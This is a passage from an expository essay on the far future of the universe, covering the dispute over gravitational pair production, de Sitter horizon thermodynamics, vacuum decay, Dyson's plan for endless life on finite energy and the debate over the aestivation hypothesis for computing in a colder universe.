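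The main criticism concerns the formula. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, tested it on cases with known answers. A purely magnetic field creates no particles, but the formula gives a negative rate, which implies that empty space stays empty with a probability above 100%. The formula also predicts that light-like particles appear in a uniformly expanding universe, where exact calculations show that none do. *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime in a New Approach to Gravitational Particle Production* (2023) criticises the approach on similar grounds.

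Wondrak, van Suijlekom and Falcke reject these objections in *Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (2023) and point to earlier work in which radiation occurs without a horizon. *Effective Action and Gravitational Pair Production in (A)dS Spacetime* (2024) gives them some further support, noting that a formula from 1999 reduces to theirs in empty space around a mass.

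Creating a pair of particles takes energy, and a gravitational field can supply it only if the field changes with time. Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli (2024) argue in *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions* that the disputed derivation lost this condition because it prematurely dropped the terms describing the change. Their detailed proof covers weak fields, a condition that fits white dwarfs better than neutron stars. But the underlying argument, which *Lectures in Quantum Gravity* (2024) also presents, applies to static spacetimes generally, because no particles appear if nothing about the vacuum changes from one moment to the next. It doesn't apply to black holes, which have horizons and form by collapse. Unless someone finds a flaw in that reasoning, the longer lifetimes for dead stars are the better estimate.

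### The de Sitter state

After the last black holes evaporate, only thinly spread particles and radiation remain. Expansion separates them until a typical region the size of the event horizon contains nothing. Space then approaches the de Sitter state, in which dark energy is the only significant ingredient and the expansion rate H is constant. H will be 1.81 × 10^-18 per second with the values Cortês and colleagues recommend, and the horizon will be c/H, or 17.5 billion light years, away.

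Gary Gibbons and Hawking argued in 1977 that this horizon has a temperature, just as a black hole's does. Both temperatures follow from one rule,

T = ħg/(2πkc),

where g is the acceleration at the horizon. For a black hole, g is GM/r² with r = 2GM/c², which gives Hawking's formula. Dark energy pushes objects apart with acceleration H²r, which at r = c/H is cH. The temperature is then

T = ħH/(2πk) = (1.05 × 10^-34 × 1.81 × 10^-18)/(2π × 1.38 × 10^-23) = 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin.

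The horizon also has an entropy, equal to a quarter of its area in units of the Planck area, Għ/c³. With an area of 4π(c/H)²,

S/k = πc⁵/(GħH²) = 3.3 × 10^122.

The microwave background will fall to the horizon temperature after the universe has doubled in size about a hundred times, which will take about 1.2 trillion years. Small stars will still be shining then. Empty space will stop getting colder, but stars and black holes will stay warmer than it for much longer.

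In full equilibrium no free energy is left, so an agent can do nothing. It could not draw power from the horizon's radiation, because that radiation has the same temperature in every direction and its typical wavelength is several times the distance to the horizon, so no collector could fit inside. An agent could keep going only on free energy it had stored beforehand. The plans for living or computing within these limits, which the next sections examine, all depend on using such a store slowly or late.

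### Fluctuations and recurrences

Systems in equilibrium still fluctuate. The air in a room could by chance gather in one corner, though the probability is extremely small. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002) that the de Sitter state behaves the same way. If the horizon's entropy counts all the possible states of the region inside it, there are about e^(3 × 10^122) of them. A closed system with a finite number of states eventually returns arbitrarily close to any earlier state, including one like the Big Bang. The wait is so long that counting it in seconds or in billions of years makes no practical difference.

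Smaller fluctuations are far more common. The chance that an object of energy E appears from equilibrium is roughly e^(−E/kT), which for one kilogram at the horizon temperature is e^(−3 × 10^69). In endless time, such objects would appear over and over. Some would be brains with false memories, called Boltzmann brains, and they would vastly outnumber observers with a real past. Anyone who believed this would have to doubt the astronomical evidence that led to the belief. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind stressed that most worlds produced by fluctuations would have less orderly histories than ours, and suggested that dark energy is therefore probably not a true constant.

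Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack disputed the premise in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014). They argued that a quantum system in its equilibrium state does not change at all. A measuring device would record varying results, but the de Sitter state contains no device or anything else that would turn the possibilities into events. If the number of possible states is infinite, a region settles into this unchanging state and stays there. They accepted that recurrences would still happen if the number is finite. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the horizon entropy accounts for every state, which requires a theory of quantum gravity to settle. It also depends on what counts as an event in quantum mechanics, where they rely on the many-worlds interpretation.

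An agent could not rely on fluctuations even if they occur. It would have to survive without fuel for an inconceivably long time, and a fluctuation large enough to restore its fuel would be much rarer than one that produced a short-lived copy of the agent.

### If the vacuum is unstable

All these dates assume that empty space keeps its present properties. It might not. A ball in a mountain hollow is stable against small pushes even if there is a deeper valley beyond the ridge, and the vacuum may likewise be in a state that does not have the lowest possible energy. Quantum effects would then occasionally carry a tiny region into a lower state. Sen (2015), in *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday*, gives the energy of such a bubble of radius r as

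−Ar³ + Br².

The first term is the energy released inside the bubble, and the second is the energy needed to form its surface. A small bubble's surface needs more energy than its interior releases, so the bubble collapses. Once r exceeds B/A, the bubble grows, and its wall accelerates towards the speed of light, so no warning could arrive usefully ahead of it. Even the elementary particles would be different inside the bubble, so nothing familiar could survive there.

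The Standard Model, the current theory of particles, gives one reason to take this seriously. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the top quark, the heaviest known particle, affects the Higgs field so that a lower-energy state exists at very high field values. The vacuum would be completely stable if the top quark's mass were below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. Two of the measurements compared in the paper lie within about one standard deviation of this limit, and another lies 2.6 standard deviations above it.

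Even if the vacuum is unstable, it should last an extremely long time. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) calculates that 10^-871 decay bubbles form per billion years per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years). The horizon of the de Sitter state encloses about 650 cubic gigaparsecs, so an observer there would wait about 10^877 years on average for a bubble. That is long after the last black holes have evaporated, but long before even a one-kilogram fluctuation is expected.

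The exponent is very uncertain. The decay rate contains a factor of e^(−1/(6|a|)), where a measures the strength of the Higgs field's interaction with itself, so a 1% change in a shifts the rate by at least eight powers of ten. The 2024 correction altered one contribution by 6% and raised the rate a millionfold. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) shows that in the crudest version of the calculation the vacuum would have decayed long ago, a result that better approximations avoid. *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (2024) also stresses this sensitivity. Undiscovered particles could matter more than any of these refinements. Some would remove the instability, and *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) discusses others that could make it much worse.

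Sen expects our vacuum to decay eventually, because string theory, a candidate theory of quantum gravity, appears to allow many kinds of vacuum, some with less energy than ours. Since the universe has lasted 13.8 billion years, he reasons that its half-life is probably not much below ten billion years. Its survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if a bubble of lower-energy vacuum had already reached us. Max Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this problem in 2005. They argued that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed fairly late, they inferred that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

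Sen's proposed escape from vacuum decay relies on accelerating expansion. Once settlements are far enough apart, no bubble can cross the growing gaps between them, so no single bubble can destroy them all. If two settlements are ten billion light years apart, a bubble that starts midway can still reach both until light's remaining range drops below five billion light years, about 20 billion years from now.

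To keep one settlement in every horizon-sized region, their number would have to grow eightfold each time distances doubled. Adding settlements faster wouldn't help, because a single bubble would destroy neighbouring ones together. Sen admits that the growth must stop, because the settlers start with a finite amount of matter and each new settlement needs a minimum amount. After that, the number of settlements would halve with every half-life. With a billion isolated settlements, the last would survive about 30 half-lives. The plan would multiply the expected survival time by a few dozen but take enormous resources, and Sen recommends it only if the risk turns out to be high.

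If the vacuum had a half-life of ten billion years, spreading out would gain settlers some 300 billion years, and those who spread out for other reasons would get this protection without extra effort. At the Standard Model's decay rate, the expected wait for the first bubble would be almost 800 orders of magnitude longer than the time settlers would take to run out of free energy.

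## Dyson's plan for endless life on finite energy

A civilisation that spends its stored energy at a steady rate will eventually run out. Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, calculated that by spending the energy ever more slowly, it could draw an infinite amount of experience from a finite store. He wrote nearly two decades before astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he assumed an open universe without dark energy, one that would expand for ever and get colder without limit. He also assumed that protons never decay.

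### Living more slowly

Dyson's plan requires consciousness to depend on a creature's structure, not on what it is made of. If consciousness needed flesh and blood, life would need warmth and liquid water, and would end when its galaxy's free energy ran out. Dyson did not claim to know which is true, but adopted the more hopeful answer as a working hypothesis.

He then proposed a scaling rule for a hypothetical copy of a living creature, with every energy reduced by the same factor and surroundings colder by that factor. A quantum system changes at a rate proportional to its energies, so the copy would go through the same states more slowly. Dyson supposed that it would be alive and have exactly the same subjective experience as the original. The rule compares different creatures, each adapted to its own temperature. It does not apply to a single animal cooling down, such as a lizard on a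 cold morning, whose metabolism drops much more steeply. Nobody can test the rule at present, and ordinary chemistry could not produce such copies, because the strength of the bonds between atoms is fixed.

If the rule holds, the amount of time a creature experiences is

u = f ∫ T dt,

where T is its temperature and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. The result, u, counts moments of consciousness, which last about a second for a person at 300 kelvin. At 3 kelvin, each moment would take 100 seconds. The power the creature needs is

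P = kfQT²,

where Q is its "complexity", the entropy it produces per moment. A person gives off about 200 watts, which makes Q roughly 10^23 bits. One factor of T is there because producing entropy costs less energy in the cold, and the other because life runs more slowly. At 3 kelvin, a person's counterpart would need 0.02 watts, and each moment would cost 2 joules instead of 200.

A finite store of energy can last through infinitely many moments because, as life cools, its power use falls faster than its pace. Suppose life goes through a series of stages, each twice as long as the one before and at half the temperature. Every stage contains the same number of moments but uses half as much energy as the one before, because it runs on a quarter of the power for twice as long. If the first stage uses one unit of energy, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds 2.

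More generally, if temperature falls as t^-p, subjective time grows without limit when p is at most 1, and total energy stays finite when p is greater than 1/2. *Universe creation on a computer* gives a related condition that does not depend on Dyson's assumptions about biology. The information a computer can process is proportional to ∫ dE/T, where dE is the energy it spends at temperature T. This integral can be infinite even if the total energy is finite.

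### The problem of waste heat

A creature in empty space can get rid of heat only by radiating it. Dyson proved that a body containing N electrons can radiate at most an amount proportional to NT³. Each time the temperature halves, a creature that follows the scaling rule produces a quarter as much heat, but it can get rid of only an eighth as much. Below a certain temperature it would overheat. Setting the two rates equal gives the minimum:

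T > (Q/N) × 0.007 kelvin.

Dyson printed the constant as 10^-12 kelvin, and later papers repeat that number, but it omits a factor in his formula, the electron's rest energy expressed as a temperature. Correcting the number does not affect his argument, which depends only on the minimum temperature being above zero.

For humanity, Dyson put Q at 10^33 bits and N at 10^42, the number of electrons in Earth's biosphere, so the minimum temperature is about 7 × 10^-12 kelvin. A society at its minimum temperature cannot reduce its power any further and will use up its store of energy. More electrons would lower the minimum, but the supply of matter is finite. A society could also lower it by becoming simpler, but it would lose some of its mental capacity.

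### Sleeping for longer and longer

Dyson's remedy was hibernation. Life would be active for a fraction g of the time and then cool down almost completely while its radiator, still at the higher temperature T, went on shedding the heat. Averaged over many cycles, the formulas become

u = f ∫ gT dt and P = kfQgT².

The minimum temperature is now also multiplied by g, so life can keep cooling if it sleeps more of the time. If g and T both fall as t^-p, subjective time is infinite when p is at most 1/2, and total energy is finite when p is greater than 1/3. Dyson used p = 3/8 as an example. The table uses this value for life that today is at 300 kelvin and always awake.

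| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Temperature, kelvin | Share of time awake | Subjective time since today, years | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | all | 0 | 100% |
| 256 | 37.5 | 1/8 | 170 billion | 50% |
| 65,536 | 4.7 | 1/64 | 830 billion | 25% |
| 16.8 million | 0.6 | 1/512 | 3.5 trillion | 12.5% |

From one row to the next, life spends half of its remaining energy and experiences four times as much as in the previous interval. The pattern can continue without end. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could live for ever on about 6 × 10^30 joules, the energy the Sun radiates in a few hours. A galaxy's energy could support a society 10^24 times as complex.

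Dyson thought immortality "hardly worthwhile" if people eventually had to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new memories. A digital memory made from a finite number of atoms has a finite capacity, so he proposed an analogue one. For example, the angle between two stars can store a number, and a society could measure that angle to more digits as the stars moved apart. The memory's capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time, so an immortal society could keep learning forever, but ever more slowly.

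### When the cooling stops

Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, accepted Dyson's scaling rule for the sake of argument and still concluded that life must end. Their simplest objection is that constant dark energy prevents the universe from cooling below the horizon temperature. A moment of consciousness costs kQT, so at a minimum temperature T_min, a store of energy E pays for at most

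E/(kQT_min)

moments. Hibernation does not help, because it spreads the moments out without making them cheaper. A refrigerator could keep life colder than its surroundings, but even a perfect one would use as much energy as the lower temperature saved.

This objection is decisive if dark energy is constant, but it does not apply to every universe with accelerating expansion. If dark energy thins out, even slowly, the horizon temperature keeps falling.

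### No unlimited supply of fuel

A civilisation could use energy at a constant rate for ever if it could keep finding new fuel. Accelerating expansion rules this out because it leaves only a finite region within reach. Krauss and Starkman argue that the recoverable energy would be finite even without acceleration.

Consider machines that collect matter and turn all of it into more machines. In a universe that contains only matter, density falls as 1/t². If each kilogram of machinery sweeps a fixed volume per year, the total mass M grows as

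dM/dt = CM/t²,

where C is a constant. Starting from mass M₀ at time t₀, it levels off at M₀e^(C/t₀), because the matter thins out too quickly for the growing fleet to keep up.

Gravity can pull in matter from farther away, but in most universes every object's pull has a limited range. The exception is a flat universe containing only matter, where ever larger structures can keep forming. Krauss and Starkman expect the largest of these structures to collapse into black holes with any inhabitants still inside. They also consider collecting background radiation, and find that even a very optimistic design could gather an infinite amount of it only by starting with roughly 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

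None of this contradicts Dyson, who assumed a finite store of energy from the start. But it does mean that his plan can work only by reducing the energy used in each moment of life. If that amount stayed fixed, finding more fuel would not make life endless.

### Waking up

The sleepers need a clock to wake them. A clock that runs throughout the hibernation is a physical system with some complexity, so it has a minimum temperature and a minimum power, and would slowly drain the energy supply. Krauss and Starkman add that even a clock that used energy only when it rang would eventually exhaust the supply.

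That stronger claim depends on how much energy each ring uses. If that energy fell in proportion to Dyson's temperature and each cycle lasted 10% longer than the one before, each ring would use about 3.5% less energy than the last. Infinitely many rings together would then use only 28 times as much energy as the first. The claim is right only if the energy per ring cannot fall below some fixed amount. Krauss and Starkman base that minimum on their argument about finite systems, which is the part of their case that Dyson disputed.

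The clock could also break. If its chance of failure per year is constant, it will eventually fail, and the sleepers cannot repair it. To have any chance of lasting for ever, it would need a failure rate that fell faster than 1/t. Cold would reduce failures caused by heat, but quantum fluctuations could still break the mechanism, and a finite amount of matter allows only finitely many spares. The same limits apply to the sleepers' bodies. These problems would arise in any universe that expands for ever.

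The radiator would also need to grow. Dyson's formula for heat loss fails once the typical wavelength of the radiation is much longer than the radiator. At 7 × 10^-12 kelvin, his minimum temperature for humanity without hibernation, that wavelength is about 400,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to the Moon. Krauss and Starkman conclude that life could keep cooling only if it grew larger as the universe expanded, whether or not the expansion accelerated.

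### Running out of states

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument tries to show that no finite system can think for ever, even if it abandons Dyson's scaling rule. Even a reversible computer, which could in principle run on almost no energy, has finitely many states if it has finitely many parts. It must eventually either repeat itself or erase old data to make room for new, and erasing data takes energy, by Landauer's principle. Krauss and Starkman say a mind that only reshuffled the same data might enjoy a kind of "nirvana", but they do not count this as life.

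Every time the system gives off heat, it drops to a state of lower energy. To do this infinitely often on a finite store of energy, it would need an endless series of states with smaller and smaller gaps between them. They argue that a finite system has no such series, because it has a lowest state and a gap between that state and the next one up. Once the temperature is far below that gap, nothing more can happen. If they are right, the plan fails in every universe, including the one Dyson had in mind.

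In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) reports that he argued with Krauss and Starkman by e-mail for two years, and that each side could repair every mistake the other found. He came to think that both were right, but about different kinds of life. A digital system stores information in separate states, and the gaps between them stay the same size however cold it gets, so digital life must end. Analogue life uses continuously varying quantities, and Dyson argued that it could go on forever.

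Dyson's example is the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that communicate by electromagnetic signals. Dyson had already suggested this form of life in 1979, for a different reason. Large objects might eventually collapse into black holes through quantum effects, whereas small dust grains might last for ever.

As the cloud cools, it expands. Its electric and gravitational energies are inversely proportional to its size, R, so a grain's typical speed falls as 1/√R. The number of quantum states open to a grain in each of three directions is proportional to its momentum times the distance it can move. This product grows as √R, so the total number of states grows as R^(3/2). The cloud never runs out of lower states, and its memory can grow without any new material.

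This answers the argument about finite states, but only for a system that can grow without limit. It does not solve the problem of reliability, since the grains would have to keep working together for ever. Dyson also notes that nobody knows whether human memory is digital, analogue or a mixture. If it is partly analogue, a mind moved into a digital computer might lose some of its qualities.

### Why the cloud cannot keep growing

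Dyson's plan needs an ever larger structure, which seems impossible in the standard cosmological model because nothing can return from beyond about 17.3 billion light years. Ord, who cites the plan as an example of this problem, points out that the existence of a limit matters more than its exact value.

Growing as far as the horizon would add little to the cloud's memory, because each doubling in size adds only one and a half bits per grain. A cloud that started with the radius of Earth's orbit would double about 50 times before it reached the horizon, and would gain 75 bits per grain. If it had the mass of the Sun and gravity alone held it together, it could grow to a radius of only about 360 light years before dark energy overcame gravity, and would gain only 37 bits per grain.

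The horizon also limits Dyson's radiator, because one that worked well at the horizon temperature would not fit inside.

### If dark energy thins out

Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, asked whether Dyson's plan could work with other kinds of dark energy. The answer depends on its equation of state, w, which is the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a constant w, the expansion rate H eventually follows

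dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H².

If w is exactly −1, H and the horizon temperature are constant. If w is even slightly above −1, H eventually falls as 1/t, and the horizon temperature falls with it. Dyson's plan requires life's temperature to fall as t^-p, with p between 1/3 and 1/2. The horizon cools faster than that, so it no longer stops life from cooling as the plan requires. The distance to the horizon also grows in proportion to t, which removes Ord's objection to structures that keep growing.

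Dark energy that thins out too slowly would still stop the plan. Freese and Kinney also consider quintessence, a hypothetical field whose energy gradually declines. In their models, the field's energy is proportional to φ^n, where φ is its strength and n is negative, and the horizon temperature falls as t^(−|n|/(4 + |n|)). The plan can work only if n is below −2. The temperature falls fast enough for n = −4, as t^(−1/2), but too slowly for n = −1, as t^(−1/5).

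They also offer a reply to the argument about finite states. As the horizon recedes, longer wavelengths fit inside it, so states of lower and lower energy become available. A system could then keep releasing heat without reaching a final state. They describe this reply as speculative and doubt whether a system with an endless supply of states still counts as finite.

Freese and Kinney concede that memory would remain finite, because accelerating expansion puts new building material out of reach. Life could still continue for ever, but each individual would eventually end by forgetting everything that made it the same person. Dyson's analogue memory would avoid this if it worked, because it could store more by taking up more room, without using more matter.

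### Power from uneven expansion

Barrow and Hervik (2003), in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, propose a source of energy that would not run out. If space expands slightly faster in one direction than in another, light travelling in the faster direction stretches more and becomes colder. Two beams that started at the same temperature then end up at different temperatures, and an engine can run on the difference. The energy ultimately comes from gravitational waves that keep the expansion uneven.

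In the open universes they study, the unevenness remains a fixed proportion of the overall expansion rate, however small it was to begin with. The amount of information a civilisation could process then grows without limit, even if its engines become less and less efficient. Krauss and Starkman's conclusion about fuel would not rule this out, because it applies to energy that machines have to gather from matter or radiation. The machines would not last forever or have unlimited memory as a result.

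Barrow and Hervik say the method works only if space is infinite and the expansion does not keep accelerating. Constant dark energy smooths out the unevenness exponentially, and they expect stable quintessence to smooth it out too. Their proposal therefore cannot be combined with Freese and Kinney's, which was meant for universes where acceleration continues.

### What remains under constant dark energy

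In the standard model, a finite store of energy cannot support infinite subjective time. Life could still follow Dyson's advice to slow down and sleep, because each moment of experience takes less energy at lower temperatures. His schedule would work as designed until life cooled to near the horizon temperature. Life that followed the table would reach that temperature about 7 × 10^95 years from now. By then it would have experienced roughly 10^32 years and would have one part in 50 billion of its energy left. Each moment would then need a fixed minimum amount of energy, so the remainder would support about 3 × 10^32 more years of experience.

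The radiator would probably become a problem earlier. A radiator as large as the region bound to the Local Group would lose efficiency below about 6 × 10^-26 kelvin, which the schedule reaches after about 10^84 years.

Proton decay could end the plan much sooner than either. If protons last 10^37 years, life on this schedule would lose its machines with 0.04% of its energy unused, after about 3 × 10^17 years of experience. That is still about 20 million times the present age of the universe. A civilisation that expected its matter to decay would do better to use its energy faster than Dyson proposed.

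## Waiting for a colder universe before computing

Dyson proposed that life use its energy ever more slowly as the universe cooled. A simpler plan is to use almost none until the universe is as cold as it will get, and to start computing then, when each joule allows more computation. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation wanting to compute as much as possible would gather resources early and then wait in this way. They call this aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

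They also offer waiting as an answer to the Fermi paradox, since older civilisations may already own the space around us and be asleep. This requires some civilisations to have matured long before us, spread widely, settled their internal conflicts and kept control of their territory. At least some of them must also choose to sleep and leave few visible traces while they do.

### What the cold is worth

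By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. One solar mass, converted entirely into energy, yields 1.8 × 10^47 joules. At today's background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so that energy could erase about 7 × 10^69 bits. At the horizon temperature of 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin, it could erase nearly 10^100 bits. This increase by a factor of about 10^30 made the hypothesis famous. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the Earth's mass, used once the universe has cooled to the horizon temperature, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if used now.

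The universe must double in size about a hundred times before the background gets that cold, which takes about 1.2 trillion years. Ord gives 1.4 trillion, as do Sandberg and colleagues. A civilisation gains nothing by saving its resources for longer than that.

### One patient galaxy against a billion helpers

If the parts of a computation never have to be combined, Ord expects a civilisation to do best by spreading out and computing in each cluster with local resources. If they do, distant galaxies have to send their results home in time. About two billion galaxies are close enough to do this, a million times as many as a natural cluster contains.

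Computers in even the nearest galaxy groups must send back their results before those groups become isolated, in about 150 billion years. The background will then be some 6,000 times colder than today, so each joule will allow 6,000 times as many erasures. Ord estimates that by 500 billion years from now, each joule will allow around a trillion times as many erasures as today. A single galaxy that waited until then could do roughly as much computing as a billion galaxies that had to finish before isolation. If it waited for the horizon temperature, it could do about 10^17 times as much as all two billion galaxies combined.

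Ord treats these figures as upper limits, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures. The same reasoning applies to a computation in which each step depends on the one before. It would best be run entirely in one very large cluster in the distant future.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate leaves the first bit alone and flips the second whenever the first is 1. Applying the gate again restores the original pair.

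A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use as much energy as the reversible gates had saved. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published a solution in 1973. The computer records every step, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state. The method takes extra time and memory, but it needs energy only to prepare the memory for the input and the answer, however long the calculation is.

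If reversible computing worked perfectly, temperature would hardly matter and there would be little reason to wait. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls the technique highly promising for a civilisation that hopes to last for ever. It considers simulating a new universe on matter drifting through empty space, and reports Krauss and Starkman's objection about erasing information.

Even a computer whose calculations required no erasure would make errors. Heat can push a bit over the energy barrier that separates 0 from 1, with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. Quantum tunnelling can also take the bit through the barrier. A computer can detect and repair such errors, but each repair moves the randomness into a spare bit, which the computer must erase before using it again. Sandberg and colleagues consider a cold universe valuable because these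 unavoidable erasures would take less energy there.

### The objection from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation can erase bits today without reducing the number it can erase later. Erasing a random bit moves its entropy somewhere else rather than destroying it. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this entropy must go into the microwave background. Heat carries more entropy per joule when it flows into something colder, so on that assumption a civilisation that waits for the background to cool can erase more bits with the same energy.

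But entropy can go into anything that does not already have the most entropy possible for its energy. Physicists call the shortfall negentropy. A system with entropy S and a maximum of S_max can absorb the entropy of

(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

random bits. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, and the background temperature does not appear in the formula.

Bennett and colleagues look for the error in the original argument by building a model in which the argument holds. In the model, a memory tape gradually fills with random bits. A store can supply a great deal of work but cannot absorb entropy, so all the entropy from the tape must go into a bath whose temperature T falls over time. Erasing N bits takes NkT ln 2 of work, which decreases as the bath cools, so the civilisation should wait. They object that such a store is unrealistic because the universe is full of objects at different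 temperatures, which can absorb entropy as well as supply work.

Imagine two identical, well-insulated blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. An engine running on the difference powers the eraser, which puts the memory's entropy into the cooler block. The process ends when both blocks are at 250 kelvin. If each block has a constant heat capacity C, their total entropy has risen by

C ln(250²/(400 × 100)) = 0.45C,

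and 0.45C/(k ln 2) bits are blank again. No heat has escaped, so the blocks still contain all their energy. If the civilisation later runs an engine between the warm blocks and a cold sky, it will get exactly 0.45C/(k ln 2) fewer erasures than if it had left the blocks untouched. The total is the same either way, so there was no reason to delay.

Waiting pays only when everything within reach has the same temperature, and the one remaining difference is between that matter and the sky. For matter with heat capacity C and temperature T_R under a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues find that the maximum number of erasures is

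N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

With matter at 300 kelvin and today's sky, the last factor is about 105. A civilisation that used this temperature difference at once would cool its matter to 2.7 kelvin. If it then used each further halving of the sky's temperature, it would gain only 0.31 per halving, or 31 over the hundred that remain. With smaller steps it would gain even less. A civilisation that waited for all hundred halvings before using the difference would get 1.4 × 10^32, so the case for patience is correct in this situation.

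Even then, a civilisation could postpone the wait. It could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use that as another bounded store, since entropy put into a sealed box can be recovered later. It could repeat this as long as it had matter for more boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no incentive to wait before it controls all accessible matter and has used up every difference within it. A colder universe gives it an additional reason to take over as much matter as possible, including matter that seems inert. Expanding civilisations should therefore be active rather than dormant. The same applies to activities other than computing, such as rearranging galaxies as art, where friction takes the place of computing errors.

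### What the objection leaves standing

The comment removes the reason to stay idle, but a colder universe would still allow far more computation. In the example, the early work yields 0.45C/(k ln 2) erasures, whereas the same blocks used at the horizon temperature would yield about 2 × 10^32 C/(k ln 2). A civilisation could do the early work and still do nearly all of its computation later, provided it kept its waste heat.

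Heat is harder to store than a fuel such as unburnt hydrogen, which needs no insulation. A civilisation that wanted an Earth-sized block of rock, initially at 250 kelvin, to retain at least half of its heat for 1.2 trillion years would need insulation that reduced heat loss from the surface roughly six-million-fold. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not examined the ultimate limits of insulation, and suggest that a civilisation able to make dark matter could use it as storage, because dark matter hardly interacts with anything.

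Some natural places to put entropy are already far colder than the sky, including the giant black holes that Sandberg and colleagues mention. M87* is at about 10^-17 kelvin, so an agent that could dump its waste heat there at that temperature could get 2 × 10^87 erasures from one solar mass today. But the hole absorbs heat close to its own temperature about as slowly as it radiates, which allows only about one erased bit a year. Hotter waste heat could flow in much faster, but would allow fewer erasures per joule.

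Sandberg and colleagues also say that a civilisation cannot refrigerate its computers without wasting energy. Bennett and colleagues reply that an ideal refrigerator stores negentropy as a temperature difference, and that the civilisation can recover the negentropy when the computer warms up again. A cold computer makes fewer errors, but this is thus a reason to refrigerate the computer, not to wait for the universe to cool.

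Bennett and colleagues add another cost that Sandberg and colleagues leave out. Driving a computation forwards creates something like friction, which is inversely proportional to the time τ taken per step. If errors also occur at a constant rate, the total entropy cost of one step is

A/τ + Bτ,

where A and B are constants. The cost is lowest at τ = √(A/B), so a civilisation short of negentropy should compute at a particular slow speed. Hanson's post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* points out that slow computing is a reason to begin early, because a slow computation needs more time.

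Sandberg and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, although Sandberg told the critics that their summary of the argument was fair. In the original paper, he and his colleagues had already accepted that ordered systems other than energy stores could be used to erase information, but supposed that making one would take work unless nature provided it. In Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, Sandberg recommends waiting "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". The critics answer that any difference in temperature is enough.

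### How cold could a computer run?

The factor of 10^30 applies only if a computer can work at the horizon temperature. The table shows how much computation one solar mass of energy could power at that temperature and at some warmer ones.

| Working temperature, kelvin | Why it matters | Wait, billion years | Erasures from one solar mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | Today's sky | 0 | 7 × 10^69 |
| 4 × 10^-4 | The sky when the Local Group becomes isolated | 150 | 4 × 10^73 |
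| 10^-8 | Below this, tunnelling causes more errors than heat does | 340 | 2 × 10^78 |
| 6 × 10^-26 | Limit for an efficient radiator as large as the region bound to the Local Group | 1,000 | 3 × 10^95 |
| 2.2 × 10^-30 | Horizon temperature | 1,200 | 10^100 |

Sandberg and colleagues also consider it sensible to start computing when the universe has cooled to 10^-8 kelvin, since further cooling hardly reduces the error rate. Further cooling does still reduce the energy needed to erase each error. They give the wait as 270 billion years, which matches today's expansion rate rather than the lower rate that applies later.

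No ordinary radiator could reach the temperature in the last row of the table, because thermal radiation at that temperature has a typical wavelength of about 140 billion light years, eight times the distance to the horizon.

A computer also warms itself. A sphere of radius r that uses power P settles at the temperature

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_h⁴]^(1/4),

where σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to its radiation and T_h is the horizon temperature. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation 50 megaparsecs in radius, the size of a supercluster. If it used just one watt in total, it would stay at 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin, more than ten billion billion times hotter than the horizon. It could still erase 3.8 × 10^33 bits per second.

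Using less power makes the computer colder, so the same energy allows more erasures. As long as the civilisation's own heat determines the computer's temperature, the total number of erasures from a fixed amount of energy is proportional to P^(-1/4), where P is the power. Running at one sixteenth of the power takes 16 times as long and doubles the total. If the energy must be used by a deadline t, the total is proportional to t^(1/4).

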